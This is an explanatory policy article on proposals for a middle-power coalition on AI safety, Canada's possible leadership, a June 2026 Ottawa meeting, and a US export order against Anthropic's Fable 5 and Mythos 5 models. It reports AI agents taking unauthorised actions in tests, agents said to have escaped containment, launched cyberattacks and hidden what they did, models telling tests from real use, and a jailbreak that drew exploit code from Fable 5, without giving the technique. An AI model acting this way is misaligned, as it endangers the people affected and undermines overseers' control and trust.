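# The proposed middle-power coalition on AI safety and Canada's possible role as its leader

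## Middle powers and the most capable AI models

A middle power is a state that has significant economic or diplomatic influence but is not a great power. Canada, Australia, South Korea and Brazil are common examples. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the great powers are the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models, and "middle power" now means more or less any other influential state. During 2026, a number of politicians, researchers and campaigners proposed that middle powers act together to make advanced AI safer, without waiting for the United States or China. Some of them, including AI policy specialists who met in Ottawa in June, thought Canada might lead the effort.

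The proposal responds to the fact that a few companies in two countries decide what the most capable AI models can do, while people everywhere live with the results. Whether a coalition could change that depends on which countries would join and what they have to bargain with, neither of which is clear from the term "middle power".

### A disputed term

Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the idea of a middle power to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who sorted states into great, middle and small and thought the middle ones strong enough to stand without outside help. In the 1940s, Canada and Australia wanted a say in the post-war settlement, and, as Robertson and Carr recount in *Is anyone a middle power?* (2023), Canadian officials put the concept forward during the negotiations that created the United Nations. The two countries hoped it would win them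 representation on the Security Council. It didn't, but the term remained in use. Its modern use therefore began with Canada arguing for its own importance, which is relevant context when Canadian leaders use the term now.

Robertson and Carr count four rival definitions:

- Functional: a middle power does a particular job in keeping the peace or the world economy stable, usually through international bodies.
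- Hierarchical: it ranks below the great powers on measures such as population, output or military spending.
- Behavioural: it acts in a certain way, building coalitions and looking for compromise.
- Identity: it calls itself a middle power.

Scholars apply the hierarchical definition inconsistently, although it should be the most objective. Canada and Australia usually rank between eighth and fifteenth in economic or military size, well above the middle of 195 states. Scholars have also tended to leave out Russia, Brazil and Iran, whose economies rank close by, for reasons that have little to do with size. The behavioural definition no longer fits well either. Higgott (2026), who helped to develop it in the 1990s, now writes that middle powers were never such good international citizens as the theory implied, and that today's middle powers hedge between Washington and Beijing issue by issue.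 Robertson and Carr examined six self-declared middle powers (Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico), found that the concept no longer helped to explain the behaviour of any of them, and advised scholars to drop it.

Politicians have not taken the advice. Patrick, who is sympathetic to middle-power diplomacy, concedes that there is no agreed definition or list of middle powers. He suggests that the category could include most members of the G20, a group of large economies, apart from the United States and China, though India, for example, sees itself as a future great power.

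Writers on AI policy use the term more narrowly. Anton Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* applies it to most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Chatham House, a research institute in London, applies it to countries that cannot compete with those two in AI but still want to influence how the technology develops. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) give the most exact definition in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a survey of existing AI rules. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of the day) but has influence as a market, as a rule-maker whose laws its neighbours copy, or as a participant in international negotiations. They dropped wealth as a criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some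 of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

Middle powers can also gain influence as suppliers. Of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey, Taiwan has the chip industry with the highest stock-market value. Leicht advises middle powers to look for bottlenecks like this between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build their economic and foreign policy around them.

This narrower definition is more useful for discussing a coalition because it groups states by a problem they share, without assuming they are virtuous. Some countries fit it awkwardly. Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral AI, both of which train general-purpose models, and the two countries count as AI middle powers only because Schwab and colleagues judge that neither company has reached the frontier. Britain is on the list even though Google DeepMind has its head office in London, presumably because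 its owner, Alphabet, is American.

### Frontier models and borders

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model that led the field two years ago may no longer qualify. General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer, and companies can build it into many products.

To make one of the most capable AI models, a developer feeds very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units and repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network performs well. This takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that chips and data centres provide for training and running AI models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research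 that Bengio, Clare and colleagues published in February 2026 with guidance from more than a hundred experts.

Legislators have used the amount of computing in a model's training to define frontier models because it is easier to measure than capability. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly adaptable base model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Schwab and colleagues use this threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. The threshold is only a rough guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements were coming increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing during use, so two models trained with similar amounts of computing can differ a good deal in what they can do.

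Governments worry about both misuse of these models and accidents. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminals and groups with links to states already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Accidents include a model inventing a fact or writing faulty code. The harm is harder to prevent when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself before anybody checks its work.

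The last worry is loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause this. Schwab and colleagues cite a later account, from July 2026, in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen events across ten test runs where AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. These incidents fall far short of a permanent loss of control, but they are the kind of behaviour that people who fear one have been predicting.

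Governments and developers look for such dangers through evaluation, the structured testing of a model's abilities and behaviour. Testers may ask a model to find weaknesses in real software, or use prompts to try to bypass its safeguards. They may also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a good result before release may not hold afterwards.

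All of these risks cross borders for much the same reason. Training determines most of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer controls the training data and safety tuning that determine whether a model can produce it, but the images can appear wherever people can use the model. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers adjusted during training, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those models, and users can remove the safeguards.

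A government can require a company on its own territory to hold a licence before it trains a model, but Canada or Kenya cannot require this of a company in California. Even if Canada banned the company's products, someone abroad could still use them to launch a cyberattack on Canadians. Schwab and colleagues' description of the makers of these models as companies that a middle power "cannot license or tax" is too strong if taken literally, because a state can tax a foreign firm's local sales, fine it or shut it out of the market. But these measures work only if the firm cares about losing the market, and most countries' markets may not matter much to it on their own.

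Middle powers are also exposed economically. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht argued that by default most countries outside the United States and China will take on all of the risk from AI and almost none of the benefit. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) emphasizes dependence, arguing that a country that runs its economy and public services on American or Chinese AI exposes them to decisions made elsewhere. A government might want a coalition for safety or for independence, and these goals don't always call for the same policy.

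### Carney's speech at Davos

The best-known call for middle powers to act together is the speech that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) described a "rupture" in the world order and said that great powers had begun to use tariffs, financial infrastructure and supply chains as weapons against countries that depended on them. He borrowed the Czech dissident Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window every morning without believing it. Carney said countries like Canada had behaved similarly by praising international rules while knowing that the strongest states exempted themselves.

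Carney's case for cooperation is mostly about bargaining. He argued that a middle power that negotiates alone with a hegemon (a dominant state) does so from weakness, and competes with other middle powers to be the most accommodating. He summed this up in a line that people quoted afterwards, "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." He also accepted that countries would want to depend less on others for energy, food, minerals and finance, but thought that joint investment in resilience would be cheaper than every country building its own fortress.

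He said Canada would pursue "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues, rather than a single bloc. Each coalition would be made up of states with enough common ground on its issue. His examples were the group of countries backing Ukraine, a trade bridge between the European Union and the Trans-Pacific Partnership that would cover 1.5 billion people, and buyers' clubs for critical minerals anchored in the G7. Higgott reads the speech as a call to depend less on the United States, not as a plan for an anti-American alliance.

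Carney gave AI one sentence in this list, apart from a mention among Canada's investments. He said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own much of the world's compute and rent it out. Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 took up the phrase. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026) reported that the strategy referred to a coalition of aligned democracies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* lists issue-based coalitions as one of three tracks in the country's current approach, along with building compute at home and passing laws against specific harms.

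Carney's Davos speech is about dependence and does not mention dangerous models, evaluation or loss of control. Advocates of a coalition on AI safety apply his bargaining argument to a different problem, which it only partly fits. A government that wants its own AI industry to avoid depending on the hyperscalers may well want fewer rules for AI developers. Patrick calls AI a "tricky" area for middle-power cooperation, partly because possible partners disagree about how to balance safety against innovation, and partly because the Trump administration presses other countries to adopt American technology.

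Membership is another difficulty. Carney spoke of democracies, which would exclude the United Arab Emirates, one of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed. Patrick would admit countries based on shared interests, so long as they support the principles of the UN Charter. He has in mind the failure of the Alliance for Multilateralism, which France and Germany launched in 2019 with some forty countries present. It achieved little because some American allies feared offending Washington, many states that were not full democracies felt unwelcome, and the project looked too European to the rest of the world.

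A harsher critique, the Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage*, points to the war in Iran. Carney at first issued a statement supporting the American and Israeli strikes, and only days later said that he did so with some regret. This is fair evidence that Canada finds it hard to break with Washington when the stakes are high. Its relevance to AI is less clear, because a war strains an alliance far more than, say, an agreement to share test results.

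### What a coalition could do

A group of middle powers that wanted to make frontier AI safer could try four things.

1. **Test models.** Members could evaluate frontier models themselves and share what they find, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does with government money and staff.
2. **Set common rules.** They could ask the same things of every developer that sells to them, on the pattern of the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.
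3. **Bargain with developers or penalise them.** They could offer or withhold something that the companies need, as when Chatham House advises countries to trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute.
4. **Build a model of their own.** They could pool chips and researchers to train a frontier model outside the United States and China, as Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes for what it terms "AI bridge powers".

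These four approaches have very different requirements. A testing body can start with a few dozen specialists and a developer willing to give them access. Common rules require legislatures to agree. Penalties require a combined market, or control of a vital supply, that a developer or its home government would not want to lose. Building a frontier model takes more money than most middle powers have ever put into a single technology, and it would add a competitor to the race that many advocates of a coalition want to slow. Events and proposals in 2026 tested all four approaches.

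## The June 2026 meeting in Ottawa

On 16 June 2026, a small group of AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second *International AI Safety Report*. According to *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, speakers and attendees thought that middle powers could create an influential new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China and possibly led by Canada. BetaKit appears to have been the only outlet to cover the meeting, and it reported no agreed text or government commitments.

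### The participants and the host

BetaKit described the participants as leaders of "government-associated AI policy organizations" and as policy writers, advisers and advocates. The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to attribute it to a person or an organisation, so BetaKit named only Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who oversaw the report. The rule did not cover his opening remarks, which he gave by video call.

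The rule helps people speak freely, but it also hides most of what a reader needs to weigh their remarks. Readers can't tell whether a given adviser works for the Canadian government, how many people agreed with them, whether anyone argued the other side, or whether anybody in the room had the power to act on the idea.

Britain, the host, had its own stake in the subject. In April, its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had said it would work with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers" on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had just tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and shown that it could exploit security weaknesses. The British government also owns the copyright in the *International AI Safety Report*, and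 its institute runs the report's secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. A discussion of that report in a British diplomatic building was likely to attract people who favoured international cooperation on safety.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to get a shared account of the evidence about general-purpose AI. Britain chose Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. The first edition came out in January 2025. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*, the response was muted because governments had by then turned to competing for dominance in AI. The second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi. More than thirty people wrote it, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, with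 Bengio as chair.

According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, including China, each nominated a member of the panel that advised on the text, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The United States did not nominate anyone. It commented on drafts but declined to put its name to the final version, although its Department of Commerce had appeared on the first edition. Its reasons are unclear, but it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have objected to international projects in general rather than to this text. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were still among the industry reviewers.

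The report's press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes it as "backed by" this panel, but panel members gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, and a disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Nominating an expert therefore didn't commit Japan or Kenya to anything. Still, most of the 29 are middle powers, and they kept their names on a safety project that the United States had left, which is some evidence of who might join a coalition.

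Bengio and colleagues described fast but uneven progress in AI capabilities. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Bengio and colleagues also reported that AI agents could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about half an hour, with a success rate of 80 percent. The length of these tasks was doubling roughly every seven months. If this trend continued, agents could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The same systems sometimes failed to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a small mistake in a long task.

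These findings were soon out of date. By the time of the Ottawa meeting, Anthropic had released Mythos, and Canada, the European Union and Japan were among the governments asking for access to it so they could prevent attacks (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026).

The findings on risk management matter more for a coalition, and they have aged better. Bengio and colleagues identified four kinds of difficulty:

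- Testing is unreliable. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests.
- Developers know much more than anyone else. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how a model did in internal tests, and they disclose only part of it. They also have systems in-house that are more capable than those they sell.
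- Incentives are poor. Much of the harm falls on people other than the developer, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Governments face a similar choice if they think that rival countries will not slow down.
- Institutions are slow. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years.

Companies have tried to fill some of these gaps themselves. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document that sets out how a developer will manage severe risks. Most frameworks contain if-then commitments, such as adding security and monitoring if tests show that a model could help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what triggers a response, and that no standardised external audits check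 whether companies comply. The frameworks also rarely put a number on acceptable risk, although regulators in aviation and nuclear power do. When a developer decides before a release that the remaining risk is acceptable, there is no established way to check the decision.

An authority of middle powers could help here, an idea that came from people at the meeting. The report by Bengio and colleagues makes no policy recommendations, but it sets out considerations for and against international coordination. Without coordination, companies can move to countries with laxer rules, and incompatible national standards can make safety measures less effective. But coordinating requires countries to give up some sovereignty and freedom to experiment, and the negotiations can drag on.

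### Bengio's case for a Canadian role

Bengio's opening remarks are the only part of the meeting on the record. He told the audience that countries like Canada had "potentially a lot to gain, but also a lot to lose" in the AI race, especially if others used the technology unsafely, maliciously or "simply to dominate us economically". He said that safety was the only way to truly reap the benefits of AI, and that Canada and its allies could continue to play a key role in putting the world on a safer path. In the remarks BetaKit quoted, he did not propose an authority over AI companies or say that Canada should lead one.

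He had argued this more fully in October 2025 at the Attention Forum, a Montreal conference on digital governance. "Canada is too small by itself to have an influence," he told Hemmadi on stage, so it should be forming partnerships. He wanted these partnerships to do two things, which have very different costs.

One was to make rules requiring developers to disclose what their systems can do, what data and resources went into them, what risks they pose and what the company is doing about those risks. Bengio accepted that regulators lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so he proposed that the law require developers to pay independent auditors or insurers to assess their products. Insurers would have a good reason to look for risks in advance because they would have to pay for any damage.

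Bengio's other proposal was to build safer AI systems jointly with the European Union and other allies. He thought that middle powers could still compete at the frontier, and that it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude otherwise. The spending figures make this difficult to believe, at least for a direct race. Brookings cites an estimate that private investment in AI in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. No coalition of middle powers could match that spending. Bengio also has a stake in the question as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that is developing an AI research tool that could also act as a guardrail on other systems. His proposal on disclosure and auditing is more plausible because it doesn't depend on winning such a race.

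A fear of concentrated power links the two halves. In an earlier conference report, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, one danger Bengio named was that a few states with the most powerful models could end up with most of the economic power. In Montreal he said that if Canada could not compete, its democracy could be weakened and its own companies wiped out.

By September 2026 Bengio was asking for something larger, saying in AFP's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he described AI agents that had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to hide what they had done. Nuclear arms control mainly binds the states that have the weapons, and the United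 States and China both hold vetoes on the Security Council. Bengio seems to see cooperation among middle powers as a step towards an agreement that includes the great powers, and perhaps as a way for smaller countries to have some say in it.

### An authority apart from Washington and Beijing

BetaKit attributed the idea of a separate authority to speakers and attendees in general. It is the most ambitious and the vaguest idea from the meeting. BetaKit did not report what the authority would do, which countries would belong to it or why a company in California would obey it. It could be anything from a laboratory that tests models with the developers' permission to a regulator that could fine the developers.

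According to BetaKit, the reason for leaving out the United States and China is that many people think they are locked in an arms race and have no interest in guardrails. There is good evidence of American reluctance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts how the United States opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance at a Security Council debate, the day before the UN launched an annual meeting on the subject. The claim fits China less well. China issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025, seventeen Chinese companies have made safety commitments, and its government nominated an expert to the panel that advised Bengio. The framework and the commitments are voluntary, so none of this restrains Chinese developers very much, but it suggests that a coalition might get further with China on some subjects, such as shared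 testing methods, than people in Ottawa assumed.

It is also unclear how much middle powers themselves want guardrails. Hemmadi reported in October 2025 that France, Germany and other European states had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act because they worried about their own technology companies. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, finds that the G7 now talks less about AI safety and more about prosperity. Six of the seven members are middle powers. Washington may be responsible for much of the G7's shift, since one reluctant member can weaken a joint statement, but the European retreat on the AI Act was largely Europe's own choice.

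Just Security, another legal site, is more pessimistic about what middle powers can do. Its article praising Canada's AI strategy remarks in passing that they have little control over the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything a person's mind can). They have little power to stop an American company from building such a system in America, but they have a better chance of finding out what it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos while other governments were still asking for access, so a middle power can examine a frontier model when the developer agrees. An authority that relied on such agreement could do useful work, but a developer could withdraw whenever the findings became inconvenient.

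### Canada and a pause

An unnamed AI policy adviser told the meeting that if Carney announced that he wanted to pause the development of AI capabilities, "nothing would happen". Canada lacked "the right chips" to make such a statement, the adviser said, and needed a coalition to get them. (The adviser presumably meant bargaining chips, though computer chips would fit too.)

The first part of this is hard to dispute, because no developer in Canada is at the frontier and Carney therefore has no frontier development to pause. Bengio had publicly made much the same point about Canada's size. The United States, by contrast, had halted the release of Anthropic models only days before the meeting.

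A coalition would not necessarily have much leverage. Countries without a frontier developer have no frontier development to pause, however many of them join. They can add a larger market or an essential supply, such as Taiwan's chips, and one country with such a supply might add more leverage than several countries like Canada. The coalition would also have to be willing to use its leverage. According to Hemmadi, the Trump administration had already warned other countries against regulating American technology companies. And a threat to shut out a frontier model is not very convincing from governments that have just asked for access to one to defend themselves.

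The same adviser also seems to have suggested a more modest role for middle powers. They would point out the dilemmas that come with more powerful models and develop safety mechanisms to prevent "real lasting harm". This role needs far less leverage than a pause.

### Follow-up to the Davos speech

The adviser also complained that Carney's January speech in Davos had led to little meaningful follow-up. On safety, that was a fair criticism in June. Crawford and colleagues call the speech's one line on AI "almost a throwaway call". They surveyed government AI strategies on three continents and found that governments were determined not to let Washington and Beijing dictate the future alone, but this shows a wish for independence rather than for joint safety rules.

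Most of the follow-up on safety came from Britain. Kendall made a statement in April, and four days before the meeting Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in an answer to Parliament that the British and Canadian AI safety institutes were working together (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Cooperation between two testing bodies is useful, but it does not place any duty on developers.

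The complaint would be less fair now. In September, Canada was among twenty countries that called for stronger oversight of AI in a joint statement during the UN General Assembly, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In October, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026) set out plans to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations. In November, Ottawa published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

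It is less clear that Canada is leading any of this. BetaKit's headline suggested it, but the article quoted nobody who said so. *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that in September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the country as "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, which sounds more like a member of a group than its leader. Solomon had also said in October 2025 that he would not bring back the previous government's proposed AI law. Canada would have an easier time persuading other governments to adopt common rules for developers if it had some of its own.

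### Employees of American AI companies

A policy advocate, again unnamed, described a recent trip to California and said that a number of people working on frontier models at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were "very concerned" about the speed of development. According to this second-hand account, the employees wanted "middle powers to step up to the plate" and worried that the American government was "not a reliable, good-faith actor".

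BetaKit got the claim from an advocate who had heard it from company employees, and neither the advocate nor the employees are named. The advocate mentioned only "a number of people" and did not tell the audience how senior they were. People who agree to talk to a visiting policy advocate are also more likely than their colleagues to want regulation. Near the top of its article, BetaKit made the claim sound broader by saying that "experts and policymakers" feared the United States was not acting in good faith. The body of the article supports only that one advocate had heard this from company employees.

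Some of the worry behind it is better supported. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) mentions an open letter in which Bengio asked employees of frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Bengio evidently believed that some of them were uneasy enough to listen, though the letter isn't evidence that they want help from foreign governments.

The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists several of Washington's moves away from safety in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A month later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, instructed its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of them. These moves, and the refusal to back Bengio's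 report, show that the administration gave safety a low priority. It was open about its position, so they do not show bad faith in the ordinary sense. "Unreliable" is easier to defend, at least from the point of view of someone who wants steady rules.

The chief executives of two of these companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publicly called instead for a coalition on AI risks led by the United States. They did so at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, which Brookings dates to 15–17 June, the same week as the Ottawa meeting. BetaKit, citing CNBC, said Carney had reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition.

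## The US order against Anthropic's models and the G7 proposal for an American-led coalition

On 12 June 2026, four days before the Ottawa meeting, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company withdrew both models from all users and did not fully restore them until 1 July. On 17 June, at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI. The order is strong evidence that the United States can control a frontier developer, but it also gives other countries a reason to hesitate before accepting American leadership.

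### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new regulation. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

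American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The licence requirement therefore covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Allies got no exemption, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban applied even to cyber defenders from America's international partners.

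Under the order, Americans could keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner, so a bank in Toronto faced the same requirement as Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

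Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. People who use Fable 5 send requests to Anthropic's servers, and the model stays there. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein still considered the government's authority plausible, most clearly over the model's weights. Anthropic complied with the order the same evening, and foreign users lost access long before a judge could rule.

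### Disputed reasons

The legal ground Lutnick cited in his letter was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

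David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon and that the export control was a last resort.

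Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When the company gave the same tasks to less capable models, several identified the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. All of the models it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small older models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but the government had at first given the company only verbal evidence. On 18 June, four members of Congress were still asking Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). If Anthropic was right, an attacker could easily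 get the same abilities from other models, so the order did little for security.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* records two less technical explanations for the order. Some people think Anthropic provoked it by giving a South Korean telecoms firm a powerful version of the model without first asking the White House. Others see it as part of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, which is hard to explain if the jailbreak was the only concern.

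The uncertainty is itself a problem for other governments. A country that wants to avoid losing access again can't tell whether to press for better safeguards, cut its companies' ties to China or hope that its supplier stays on good terms with the Pentagon.

### The return of access

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access to the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to other American and foreign Glasswing partners.

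Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that Amazon had found. The classifier blocks it more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised American officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work with the government's evaluators, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and a share of its compute for government research. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

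In less than three weeks, the United States obtained much of what Bengio wants the law to require of developers. It did so only for itself, because the promises of early access and information were made to American agencies.

The order against Anthropic's models also changed how other developers behaved. Trump's executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a scheme is not really voluntary when a company has just seen what happened to its competitor. The Center is a liberal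 think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, himself said that he had planned an open launch.

The administration reportedly finished the details of the scheme in August but did not publish them. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis (Conner, 2026), said outsiders still did not know which models the scheme covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for a middle-power coalition because, if the scheme restricts such sharing, a foreign testing institute will need Washington's permission as well as the developer's. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

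### The effect on allies

Many observers concluded from the order that one government can cut off everyone else. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, saw it as proof of how much the other G7 members depend on the United States. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reported that leading voices called the decision an own goal that had pushed allies away and weakened their common cyber defence. It also found that European and American cyber specialists still trusted each other after years of joint operations.

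Anton Leicht disagrees. He called Fable a "red herring" in his interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He judges access by parity, meaning that companies in an allied country can use the same models as companies in the American market. Nobody had Fable 5 when he spoke, so British companies were no worse off than American ones. He fears that Washington will let its own companies use a model and deny it to everyone else's, so that the American economy pulls ahead. He doubts that grave security fears would lead to this, because a government that afraid of a model would be unlikely to leave it available to every American company that wanted it.

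On paper, Lutnick's order required the outcome Leicht thinks unlikely, since it barred only foreigners from using Fable 5. Leicht is right that the order gave American companies no lead in using the model, but allies had parity only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that could check nationality could have cut off foreigners alone, and every American developer now has a reason to build such a check. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* partly defends Leicht's view, suggesting that Washington may have wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export law because it was the tool available.

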